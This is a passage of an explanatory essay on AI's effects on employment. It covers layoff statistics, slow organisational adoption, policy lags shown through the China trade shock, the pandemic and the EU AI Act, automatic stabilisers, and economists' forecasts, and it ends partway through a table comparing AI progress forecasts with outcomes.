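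### The newest aggregate figures

Employers attributed 208,000 US layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers usually lay off or dismiss each month.

The count can be too low because it leaves out firms that stop hiring, which seems to be the main way firms cut junior jobs. It can also be too high, since a company with falling sales may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas went from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, as IBTimes UK reports. The usefulness of AI did not change that much over those months, so these figures are a better measure of announcements than of automation.

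Goldman Sachs also estimates that US employment in construction related to data centres is 319,000 above its usual trend. These jobs do not directly offset the layoffs, because a dismissed graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

Statistical estimates of job losses can include jobs that firms never filled. For June 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026). A year at that rate would remove less than 0.1% of US jobs. Infobae reports another of the bank's estimates, covering the US, Canada and France, that an occupation's annual employment growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for every 10% of its work that is exposed to AI. After five years, an occupation with half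 of its work exposed would be about 2.5% smaller than it otherwise would be.

In December 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the previous year, 11% of firms using AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of other firms, and 39% of firms using AI had added staff. Among the AI users that cut staff, 24% called AI a minor reason and only 9% called it a major one. That 9% amounts to about 1% of all firms using AI. When AI played a part, 47% of employers said inexperienced staff suffered more, and 9% said experienced staff did.

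Successful firms may be more likely both to adopt AI and to hire, so the survey could miss some job losses. It also can't show what happens at a firm that loses customers to a rival using AI. But if AI had already caused mass layoffs at the firms using it, a survey of this size should have detected them. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs reached a similar view in August, describing the effects as visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

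### Whether organisations set the pace

The small effects so far fit the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so limit how fast this transformation happens. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because researchers must watch for harm and satisfy regulators.

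Like METR, they find that AI does worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers, and they think the gap is growing. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. If the gap persists, firms can hand well-defined tasks to AI but will still need people to decide what to do and judge the results.

Kapoor and colleagues think slow adoption can change. They want institutions to reform, for instance by finding safe ways to speed up drug testing, and successful reforms would shorten the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The AT&T case supports their argument well, because the company had a working machine and plenty of money and still took decades to reorganise around it.

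AI has some advantages over AT&T's dial exchanges. A supplier can add it to email, accounting or customer-service software that a firm already uses, so the firm doesn't need to put up a new building or give every customer a new telephone. A small firm can pay per task and avoid the kind of fixed costs that kept dial exchanges out of small towns.

AI agents can also do some of the work of adopting AI, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that adapting general systems to each firm's needs is expensive enough to hold back adoption. Much of this adaptation consists of writing code to connect programs, which agents do well.

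Two recent software projects give some evidence of how much this helps. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The old version had about 535,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led the work with a team's support and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

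Companies used to put off projects like these for years because they were slow and risky, so the projects are good evidence that agents can remove an obstacle to adoption. But a rewrite is an unusually suitable task, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and engineers can run the same tests on both. Users may not even notice the change. An insurer that automates claims has no old program to copy, and it also has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

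*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questions one headline result and stresses that such results need independent evaluation. The Bun and GitHub rewrites are stronger evidence because both companies had to rely on the results.

Faster coding shortens only the part of the adoption lag that firms spend on software. Suppose a firm needs three years to automate a department, half for software and half for everything else. If AI agents make the software work ten times faster, the project takes about 20 months instead of 36. Even if the software took no time, the project would still take 18 months. To cut the lag to a few months, AI would also have to speed up training, negotiation and approval.

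New firms can avoid some of these delays, since they have no old system to replace and no staff to retrain. But they need time to win customers. A company that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year needs more than five years to reach half.

Job losses may also follow a different schedule from adoption. Firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to research by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In good times a manager may keep people whom a machine could replace, since dismissals are unpleasant and the firm can afford the wages. When sales fall, the manager has a reason to cut costs and can blame the layoffs on the downturn.

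US unemployment was only 4% in November 2026, so the stable employment figures come from a period when firms had little pressure to cut jobs. If firms adopt AI agents gradually over five years and then hit a recession, they could make several years of postponed job cuts within months, when other employers are also cutting back. The Depression-era operators faced a similar combination of automation and a weak job market.

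## How quickly governments have responded

If employers made several years of postponed job cuts within months, the people they dismissed would depend on how soon a government could replace their income or help them into other work. This delay, the policy lag, has four parts:

1. **Noticing:** officials learn that something has changed and that it is more than a bad month.
2. **Deciding:** a legislature, minister or agency settles on a measure.
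3. **Implementing:** agencies write detailed rules, hire staff and build computer systems.
4. **Taking effect:** money reaches people, or a training course gets them a job.

Suppose a government takes 6 months to notice that AI is displacing office workers, 12 months to pass a retraining law and 6 months to set up courses that last 24 months. The first graduates would start looking for work four years after the displacement began. Even if the legislature passed the law in a day, the wait would still be three years.

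Different policies are slow at different stages. A central bank can change interest rates in less than a day, but the economy takes about six months to respond, according to *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a Macmillan textbook chapter. For taxes and spending, the delay is in deciding what to do. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* estimates that it can take more than a year after a recession starts for a government to begin spending more.

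Even noticing a large shock takes time. In May 2008, when the US was already in recession, professional forecasters expected unemployment of 5.5% at the end of the year, but it reached 6.9%. A shock from AI could be harder to recognise. Leicht and Ball point out in *Betting on Humans* that the first stage of lasting mass displacement would look much like ordinary industrial change, in which some people lose jobs and later find others.

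### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often deadlocked, agencies struggled to update their rules, and court cases dragged on. Some technologies therefore came under outdated rules, and others escaped real oversight. The essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes the example of privacy rules written around particular practices, which companies soon change.

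*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains why US agencies are slow. Before an agency can issue a rule, it has to analyse costs and benefits, take public comments, satisfy the president's reviewers and prepare for lawsuits. Its own lawyers can veto parts of the rule that they think a judge might reject. Many agencies avoid this process by publishing informal guidance, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

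The writer Larry Downes restated the pacing problem as a "Law of Disruption": "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, quotes this with approval and names Moore's law as a root cause. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't raise twice as many legal questions, and often raises none. The blog also gives the US government's case against Microsoft as an example, saying that competition from the Firefox and Chrome browsers overtook it. However, the government settled in 2001, three years before the first full version of Firefox and seven before Chrome.

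Dickinson accepts that making rules is slow but thinks lawmakers seldom need to write new ones, because courts can apply general principles to new machines. For example, people have long been liable for carelessly publishing false statements, including those produced by mechanical errors. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The same principle could apply to ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

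Broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, let courts deal with machines that nobody foresaw. They also leave people less sure what the law allows, as when Montana relied on a reasonable-speed standard in the 1990s. The legal scholar Bennett Moses argues that institutions have to keep adapting the law, because technology-neutral wording may treat existing technologies fairly and still fail with later ones.

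Courts can do much less about lost jobs than about defamation or car crashes. A US clerk whose employer replaces them with cheaper software usually has no grounds to sue. Existing law matters more in countries that restrict dismissal. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating the work with AI. That ruling needed no new statute, but it protects only people who already have jobs.

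Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) objects that technology can't outpace society, because society's ability to adapt limits how fast it adopts anything new. AT&T's sixty-year switch to dial telephones supports this for firms. But workers have to adapt to the machines their employers adopt, and telephone operators lost work and pay even though AT&T moved slowly.

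### Trade with China

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the US surged. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the surge eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline.

Those losses averaged 18,000 to 24,000 a month, just over 1% of the usual number of layoffs and dismissals. They barely showed in national figures, and economists published the first prominent estimates of them about a decade after the surge began. But the losses were severe in towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics. More than a third of manufacturing workers lived in areas where the shock eventually removed at least one manufacturing job in seven.

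The affected places recovered better than their original factory workers. By 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the factory jobs lost, and from then on employment grew faster in exposed areas than elsewhere. The new jobs were mostly in low-paid services, and many went to young people and immigrants. Few of the original factory workers took these jobs, and fewer than before moved away. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their pay grew more slowly. As a group, they still earned less in 2019 than comparable workers in less exposed areas, although those who had started in the top third of earners had nearly caught up.

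Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance for such workers in 1962, so in this case the government did not need time to decide on a response. The benefits were also generous by US standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2014), people could draw unemployment insurance and trade payments for a combined 117 weeks, sometimes 130.

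The programme failed mainly because it reached few people. The Department of Labor's *TAA Information Activities for FY 2003* (2008) gives figures for the fiscal years 2003 to 2007, which add up as follows:

| | People | Share of those covered |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered (estimate) | 732,000 | 100% |
| Started receiving basic income support | 281,000 | 38% |
| Started training | 220,000 | 30% |

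Some of the others had probably found new jobs quickly. But many who lost work because of trade were never covered, since workers had to petition the government as a group and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. A waiter had little chance of qualifying if his restaurant closed after the local factory shut down.

In *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson call the programme's effect on incomes in exposed areas "vanishingly small". In an early draft of this research, they found that other government payments, such as disability and medical benefits, rose about a hundred times as much but still fell far short of replacing the lost income. The US government raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, some eight years after the import surge had levelled off, but employment in the protected industries did not grow.

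Officials running a similar programme for AI would find it harder to identify whom to help. They can count imported chairs, but they can't easily tell whether a company dismissed an accountant because of AI, a weak market or both, and employers' explanations are unreliable.

The trade programme is no longer open to newly displaced workers. According to the Department of Labor, termination rules limited it to people laid off before 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched.

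### The pandemic

In March 2020 governments acted within days. New claims for US unemployment insurance rose from about 280,000 to more than 3 million in a week. The figure came out on 26 March, and President Trump signed the CARES Act the next day. The act added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July, extended how long benefits were paid and created a new benefit for self-employed people.

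Implementing the law took longer than passing it. Some states were paying the extra $600 by mid-April, but many self-employed people waited until May or later, because states had to build new systems to handle their claims. Lawmakers had wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but they settled on a flat sum because many old state computers couldn't calculate individual amounts. The economists Ganong, Noel and Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned.

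Speed also made fraud easier. At first, self-employed applicants could certify their own eligibility without proving past work. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

The UK had no existing scheme for paying idle workers' wages. The government announced the furlough scheme on 20 March 2020, opened it to claims on 20 April and paid employers within about six working days. It covered 80% of an employee's usual wage, up to £2,500 a month. The scheme cost about £70 billion over 18 months and supported 11.7 million jobs, or roughly £6,000 per job. The tax authority estimated error and fraud at about 5%. Employers claimed through a payroll system that already held their employees' pay records, which probably explains much of the difference from the US.

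The Macmillan chapter suggests that parliamentary systems such as the UK's decide faster than the US, where both houses of Congress and the president must agree. In this emergency, the two countries decided within about a week of each other, so political urgency mattered more than their systems of government.

AI is unlikely to create the same urgency. During the pandemic, people knew why the shops had closed, and US unemployment rose from 3.5% to almost 15% in two months. A gradual decline in junior office jobs would give legislators no obvious moment to act. Furlough also suits a temporary shutdown, and people expected the shops to reopen. If software has permanently taken over a job, paying the employer to keep the worker on only delays the worker's search for another job.

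### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example of slow AI law. It sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the delay that followed let lawmakers add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had largely missed.

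| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 (postponed) | 5 years 7 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (postponed) | 6 years 7 months |
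| Duties for AI used as a safety component in products | 2 August 2028 (postponed) | 7 years 3 months |

The three postponed dates come from Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before that, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

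Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, so implementation had become the slow part. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law, and that the same deal banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The EU can move much faster when it changes a few provisions than when it writes a whole framework.

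How far could the cost of automating a task fall while legislators debate a law? The Act took just over 39 months, or 3.28 years, to go from proposal to force. If a cost falls *f*-fold each year, it falls *f*^3.28-fold in that time. For a task that a machine could do for $400 at the start:

| Yearly fall in cost | Total fall in 39 months | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51-fold, the historical rate for computing | 4-fold | $104 |
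| 4.7-fold, the rate for AI scores first reached two years earlier | 160-fold | $2.50 |
| 13-fold, the average for a fixed AI score | 4,500-fold | 9 cents |

This illustration doesn't measure what happened between 2021 and 2024, because most of the AI price data start in 2023. It also leaves out costs that don't fall, such as human checking.

Even a 4,500-fold fall in cost would not show that the Act had failed. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants has the same reasons to test it for bias whether screening each application costs a dollar or a hundredth of a cent. The Act also does not aim to prevent layoffs, so its timetable is little guide to whether help for displaced workers would arrive in time.

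Falling costs cause problems for rules that contain a technical number. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, the cost of that much computing halves about every 1.7 years, so more and more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Cheaper AI may also give regulators many more systems to inspect, even if the rules stay the same.

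### What governments are doing about AI and jobs

Few policies aimed at job losses from AI have become law. Most of the measures already in place are older or broader:

| Type of measure | In place | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | A US Senate bill from November 2025 would require quarterly reports on AI-related job cuts |
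| Retraining | Singapore has given citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 in training credit since 2024 | Larger programmes for displaced office workers |
| Wage insurance | The US trade programme covered older workers but is closed to new layoffs | Insurance for workers of any age, whatever the cause |
| Taxes | South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment from 2018 | Robot taxes, taxes on AI use, levies on data centres |
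| Limits on dismissal | General employment law in Europe and China | Automation bans, compulsory reviews before layoffs |
| Sharing AI profits | – | A citizens' dividend in South Korea, shares in AI companies for Americans |

Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* adds that China has urged companies to adopt AI without laying off workers, which puts pressure on them but is not a new law. The profit-sharing ideas it describes are tentative. When a South Korean presidential adviser suggested a profit-sharing dividend in 2026, the stock market fell 5% and the adviser backtracked.

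Layoff reports could help reveal a problem sooner, but only if employers answer honestly. Even then, they would miss companies that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Payroll records would show the drop in hiring without relying on employers' explanations.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. Under the US trade programme, workers aged 50 and over received half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $38,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and receive the maximum $10,000, or 42% of the loss. The payments would then stop, even if the person never earned $50,000 again. Hindustan Times argues that such insurance can eventually pay for itself by helping people find better work. That is plausible when suitable jobs exist, but less so if AI is lowering pay in many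 occupations at once.

A tax on AI use would do more to raise money than to slow automation. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from using AI models. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the decline would offset a 3% tax in about four days. Hindustan Times expected Anthropic's revenue to reach a yearly rate of $50 billion by mid-2026, so the tax would raise about $1.5 billion a year from that company, enough to pay 128,000 people $450 a week for six months. A tax set as a percentage of revenue also keeps pace with spending, while a fixed tax per token would soon be either too small to matter or high enough to deter use.

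Leicht and Ball oppose automation bans, compulsory reviews before layoffs and job guarantees. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others showing that strict job protection reduces innovation and makes it harder for new firms to enter a market and for workers to move between industries. They also argue that nobody knows which workers AI will affect or when, so preserving today's jobs would be expensive and based on a guess.

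Keeping existing workers on gives them time to adjust, as it did in the German factories that installed robots. But the harm then falls on people entering the workforce, who already seem to be losing the most from AI.

### Help that starts automatically

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that respond to a downturn without a new decision. When people lose their jobs, they pay less income tax and can claim unemployment insurance under existing law. Nobody has to identify the cause of the job losses or pass a bill, although officials still need to process the claims.

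Tying benefits to the unemployment rate is a large advantage when nobody can predict the date of a shock. The $600 weekly supplement to US unemployment benefits had a fixed end date instead. It expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still about 10%, and Congress took until late December to agree on a smaller replacement. If the law had tied the supplement to the unemployment rate, people would have kept receiving it until the job market improved.

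The US already extends unemployment insurance automatically when a state's unemployment rises far enough. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the extension can add 13 or 20 weeks. Under one common version of the rule, the state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years.

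AI could do serious harm without activating that rule. In a state with a workforce of 5 million and 4% unemployment, if AI put 50,000 call-centre workers and programmers out of work, unemployment would rise to only 5%, and none of them would get the extra weeks. If unemployment instead stayed at 8% for more than two years, it would no longer meet the second condition of being 10% higher than before, so the extension would stop even though jobs were still scarce.

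Unemployment insurance also depends on past earnings, so a graduate who never finds a first job usually gets nothing. Self-employed translators and designers are generally excluded too, now that the pandemic benefit has ended. Both groups are among the people most exposed to AI. A government could close the gap in advance by setting up a benefit for people without a recent work record, along with the computer systems to pay it.

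Wage insurance could work automatically in the same way. The tax authority already knows what people earned before and after changing jobs, so it could pay anyone whose earnings fell after a layoff, without requiring a petition or proof that AI was responsible. Some money would go to people who lost work for other reasons, but the programme would avoid the main fault of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

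Retraining is harder to make automatic because someone has to choose what to teach. Hindustan Times cites Denmark, where the state helps people find and train for new occupations and has shortened their time out of work. But if the price of an AI skill falls 4.7-fold a year, it falls 22-fold over a two-year course. At 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold. AI might therefore do the new job much more cheaply by the time the student qualifies. Short courses linked to actual vacancies carry less of this risk than long courses chosen from a forecast.

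Automatic benefits also need funding that survives the shock. US employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, which brings in less when they employ fewer people. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* proposes that the EU stress-test its benefits, training and tax systems. One scenario would assume that half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, rather than the 20 to 25 years that planners commonly assume. Working through this scenario, which is not a forecast, would show which systems fail first.

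A rough calculation suggests that the US could afford to support workers through a short shock. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% in a workforce of 170 million, about 10 million more people would be out of work. Paying each of them $450 a week for 26 weeks would cost about $120 billion, far less than the roughly $900 billion in unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. But those payments would end after six months, whereas many factory workers hit by Chinese imports were still earning less almost two decades later.

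## What experts forecast and how earlier forecasts fared

How much a government should spend preparing for mass job displacement depends on how likely it is and how soon it might come. Price trends and tests of AI agents aren't enough to estimate either, because job losses also depend on what employers, customers and lawmakers do. Experts can at least try to weigh all of these factors together.

### A warning without numbers

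On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a joint statement. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek organised it with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatures.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reprints the four-sentence statement in full. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They say this could bring large-scale job losses as well as big gains in living standards. They urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics now and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

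Korinek argued in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late. The slow spread of electric motors and dial telephones supports the point about earlier technologies. The claim about AI is a forecast, and neither Korinek nor the statement gives it a probability. The ten-year window applies to AI's power, not to job losses, and the statement doesn't mention how fast costs might fall.

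The text uses only "may" and "could", so people with very different expectations can sign it. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although in 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The signatories also disagree about remedies. Acemoglu wants companies to stop trying to build machines that replace people, while Korinek has argued for income support that doesn't depend on having worked. Axios also quotes the economist John Cochrane, who objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

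Some signatories have a financial interest in the subject. They include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). But financial interest can't explain why economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen also signed.

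Two months later, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) modelled modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. Korinek, an organiser of the statement, therefore treats a barely visible effect as one of the possibilities worth planning for.

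### What economists say about jobs

Three polls from 2026 asked economists more directly about employment. The Wall Street Journal questioned 16 economists for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), in Chicago Booth Review, describes a poll that the University of Chicago's Clark Center conducted of its regular panel. The third poll came from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-listing site.

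| Poll | Question | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | What will AI do to the total number of jobs? | None given | 5 net loss, 8 no change, 2 net growth |
| Clark Center | Will AI substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries? | 10 years | Under 10% agreed, a quarter disagreed, almost two thirds were uncertain |
| Indeed | Will AI help or hurt US employment? | 1 year | 52% at least a mild drag, 35% a gain, 13% no effect |

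The Wall Street Journal result is easy to misread because respondents could predict a net loss for different reasons and over different periods. Bharat Chandar, who worked with Brynjolfsson on the payroll study of young workers, was one of the five who predicted a net loss. He explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that the question set no time limit, so he answered with about 50 years in mind. He expects fewer people to work mainly because AI will make them rich enough not to need to, through cheaper goods and income from capital. He also warns that the transition could be painful. His answer was not a forecast of sudden layoffs, though someone who expected mass unemployment by 2030 would have given the same one.

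The Clark Center asked its panel a clearer question, and most of the answers were uncertain. The panel was more willing to predict lower pay, with more than half agreeing that AI would reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years. A small majority of Indeed's panel called AI a drag on employment, but on average the panel expected US unemployment to rise only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027.

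Forecasters outside economics departments can be gloomier. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss forecasts from Metaculus, a site where people compete to predict events. Unlike the government's projections, these forecasts point to a possible fall in total US employment by 2035.

### Forecasts that assume cheap, capable AI

The most detailed study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked people to forecast the economy assuming a stated amount of AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average.

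Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030. Economists on average gave 39% to slow progress, in which AI remains an assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. They gave 47% to moderate progress, in which AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Forecasts for the rapid scenario therefore describe what would happen after most tasks had passed break-even.

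These are the economists' median forecasts:

| | Recent level | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | About 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

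AI experts expected more disruption than the economists did under rapid progress, with 5.3% growth and 8% unemployment in 2050. Superforecasters were closer to the economists on growth, at 4%. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some AI optimists predict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, while the economists forecast 6% for 2030 even under rapid progress.

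Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary economic growth most often gave slow adoption as the reason, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as earlier examples. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues describe the rapid-scenario medians as large changes with historical parallels. Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, they estimate that AI would reduce the US workforce by about 10 million people by 2050. The same comparison already gives a gap of just over two percentage points, or about 6 million people, by the start of 2030. That is roughly 125,000 people a month over four years, five to seven times the pace at which Chinese imports eliminated US factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. Some of those people would be choosing to retire early. Even so, the median economist expects a fast shock to the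 labour market if AI progress is rapid, and the support available to workers in the 2000s failed to cope with a much slower one.

The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. For 2050 under rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, gives an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the workforce. When the researchers pooled the economists' individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that this share would fall below 45% in that scenario. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 2%. A government might reasonably prepare for even a 2% chance, because the outcome would mean tens of millions of people leaving work.

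### Where the experts disagree

Economists' forecasts of AI's effects spread further apart when they all assumed the rapid scenario. This counts against a 2025 argument by Cunningham, later one of the statement's organisers, that economists disagree about these effects because they expect different levels of AI progress. Differences between scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from uncertainty about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

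Part of that may be an illusion, since two economists can read the same description of rapid progress and picture different scenarios. If the result is broadly right, though, a better measurement of AI's time horizon would settle little of the argument about jobs, while evidence on how firms use AI and where displaced workers go would settle more.

The economists also disagreed with the public about policy, with 14% of them supporting a guaranteed government-funded job for everyone, compared with 57% of the public. About 72% of the economists supported retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year. The economists expected these grants to raise workforce participation by one percentage point by 2030 under rapid progress, which would offset almost half of the early gap. Some doubted that any such programme could keep up with machines that learn faster than people retrain.

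The people who answered were not typical of those invited. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The researchers tried to recruit famous names, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that group. Participants were younger and more often European than the people invited, although adjusting for experience and region changed the results little. Economists with a strong interest in AI were probably also more willing to spend eight hours on the questions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the dangers of AI, paid for the study, but the main forecasts are not dramatic enough to suggest that its funding biased them.

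### Alarms that came too early

In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The committee believed that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. It expected jobs to stop being a dependable way to distribute income, so it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income. The committee didn't predict an unemployment rate for any particular year, but it thought the new era had already begun. US unemployment was then about 5% and fell to 3.5% by 1969, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War.

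The BBC made a similar mistake in 1978. In the programme description for a documentary about microprocessors, quoted by the Chicago Booth Review, it promised driverless tractors and warehouses without staff, and said the chips would "cost millions of jobs". Someone watching only the headline figure could have thought the forecast had come true when British unemployment passed three million four years later, but economists mostly blame high interest rates and a strong pound.

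In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations that computers could potentially take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702. They said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate, which would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Even so, their result is often cited as a prediction that 47% of US jobs would disappear. By 2023 the US had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013, which refutes that prediction but barely tests the original estimate, because firms may still employ people to do jobs that machines could do.

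These cases overrepresent failed forecasts, because people retell alarms that look foolish afterwards more often than correct ones, such as a warning to telephone operators that they would lose their jobs.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions from the previous 18 months or so with what happened by October 2026. The predictions come from surveys of AI researchers, a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, *AI 2027* (a scenario of unusually fast progress), and Todd's own March 2025 essay on whether human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

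| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, again above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
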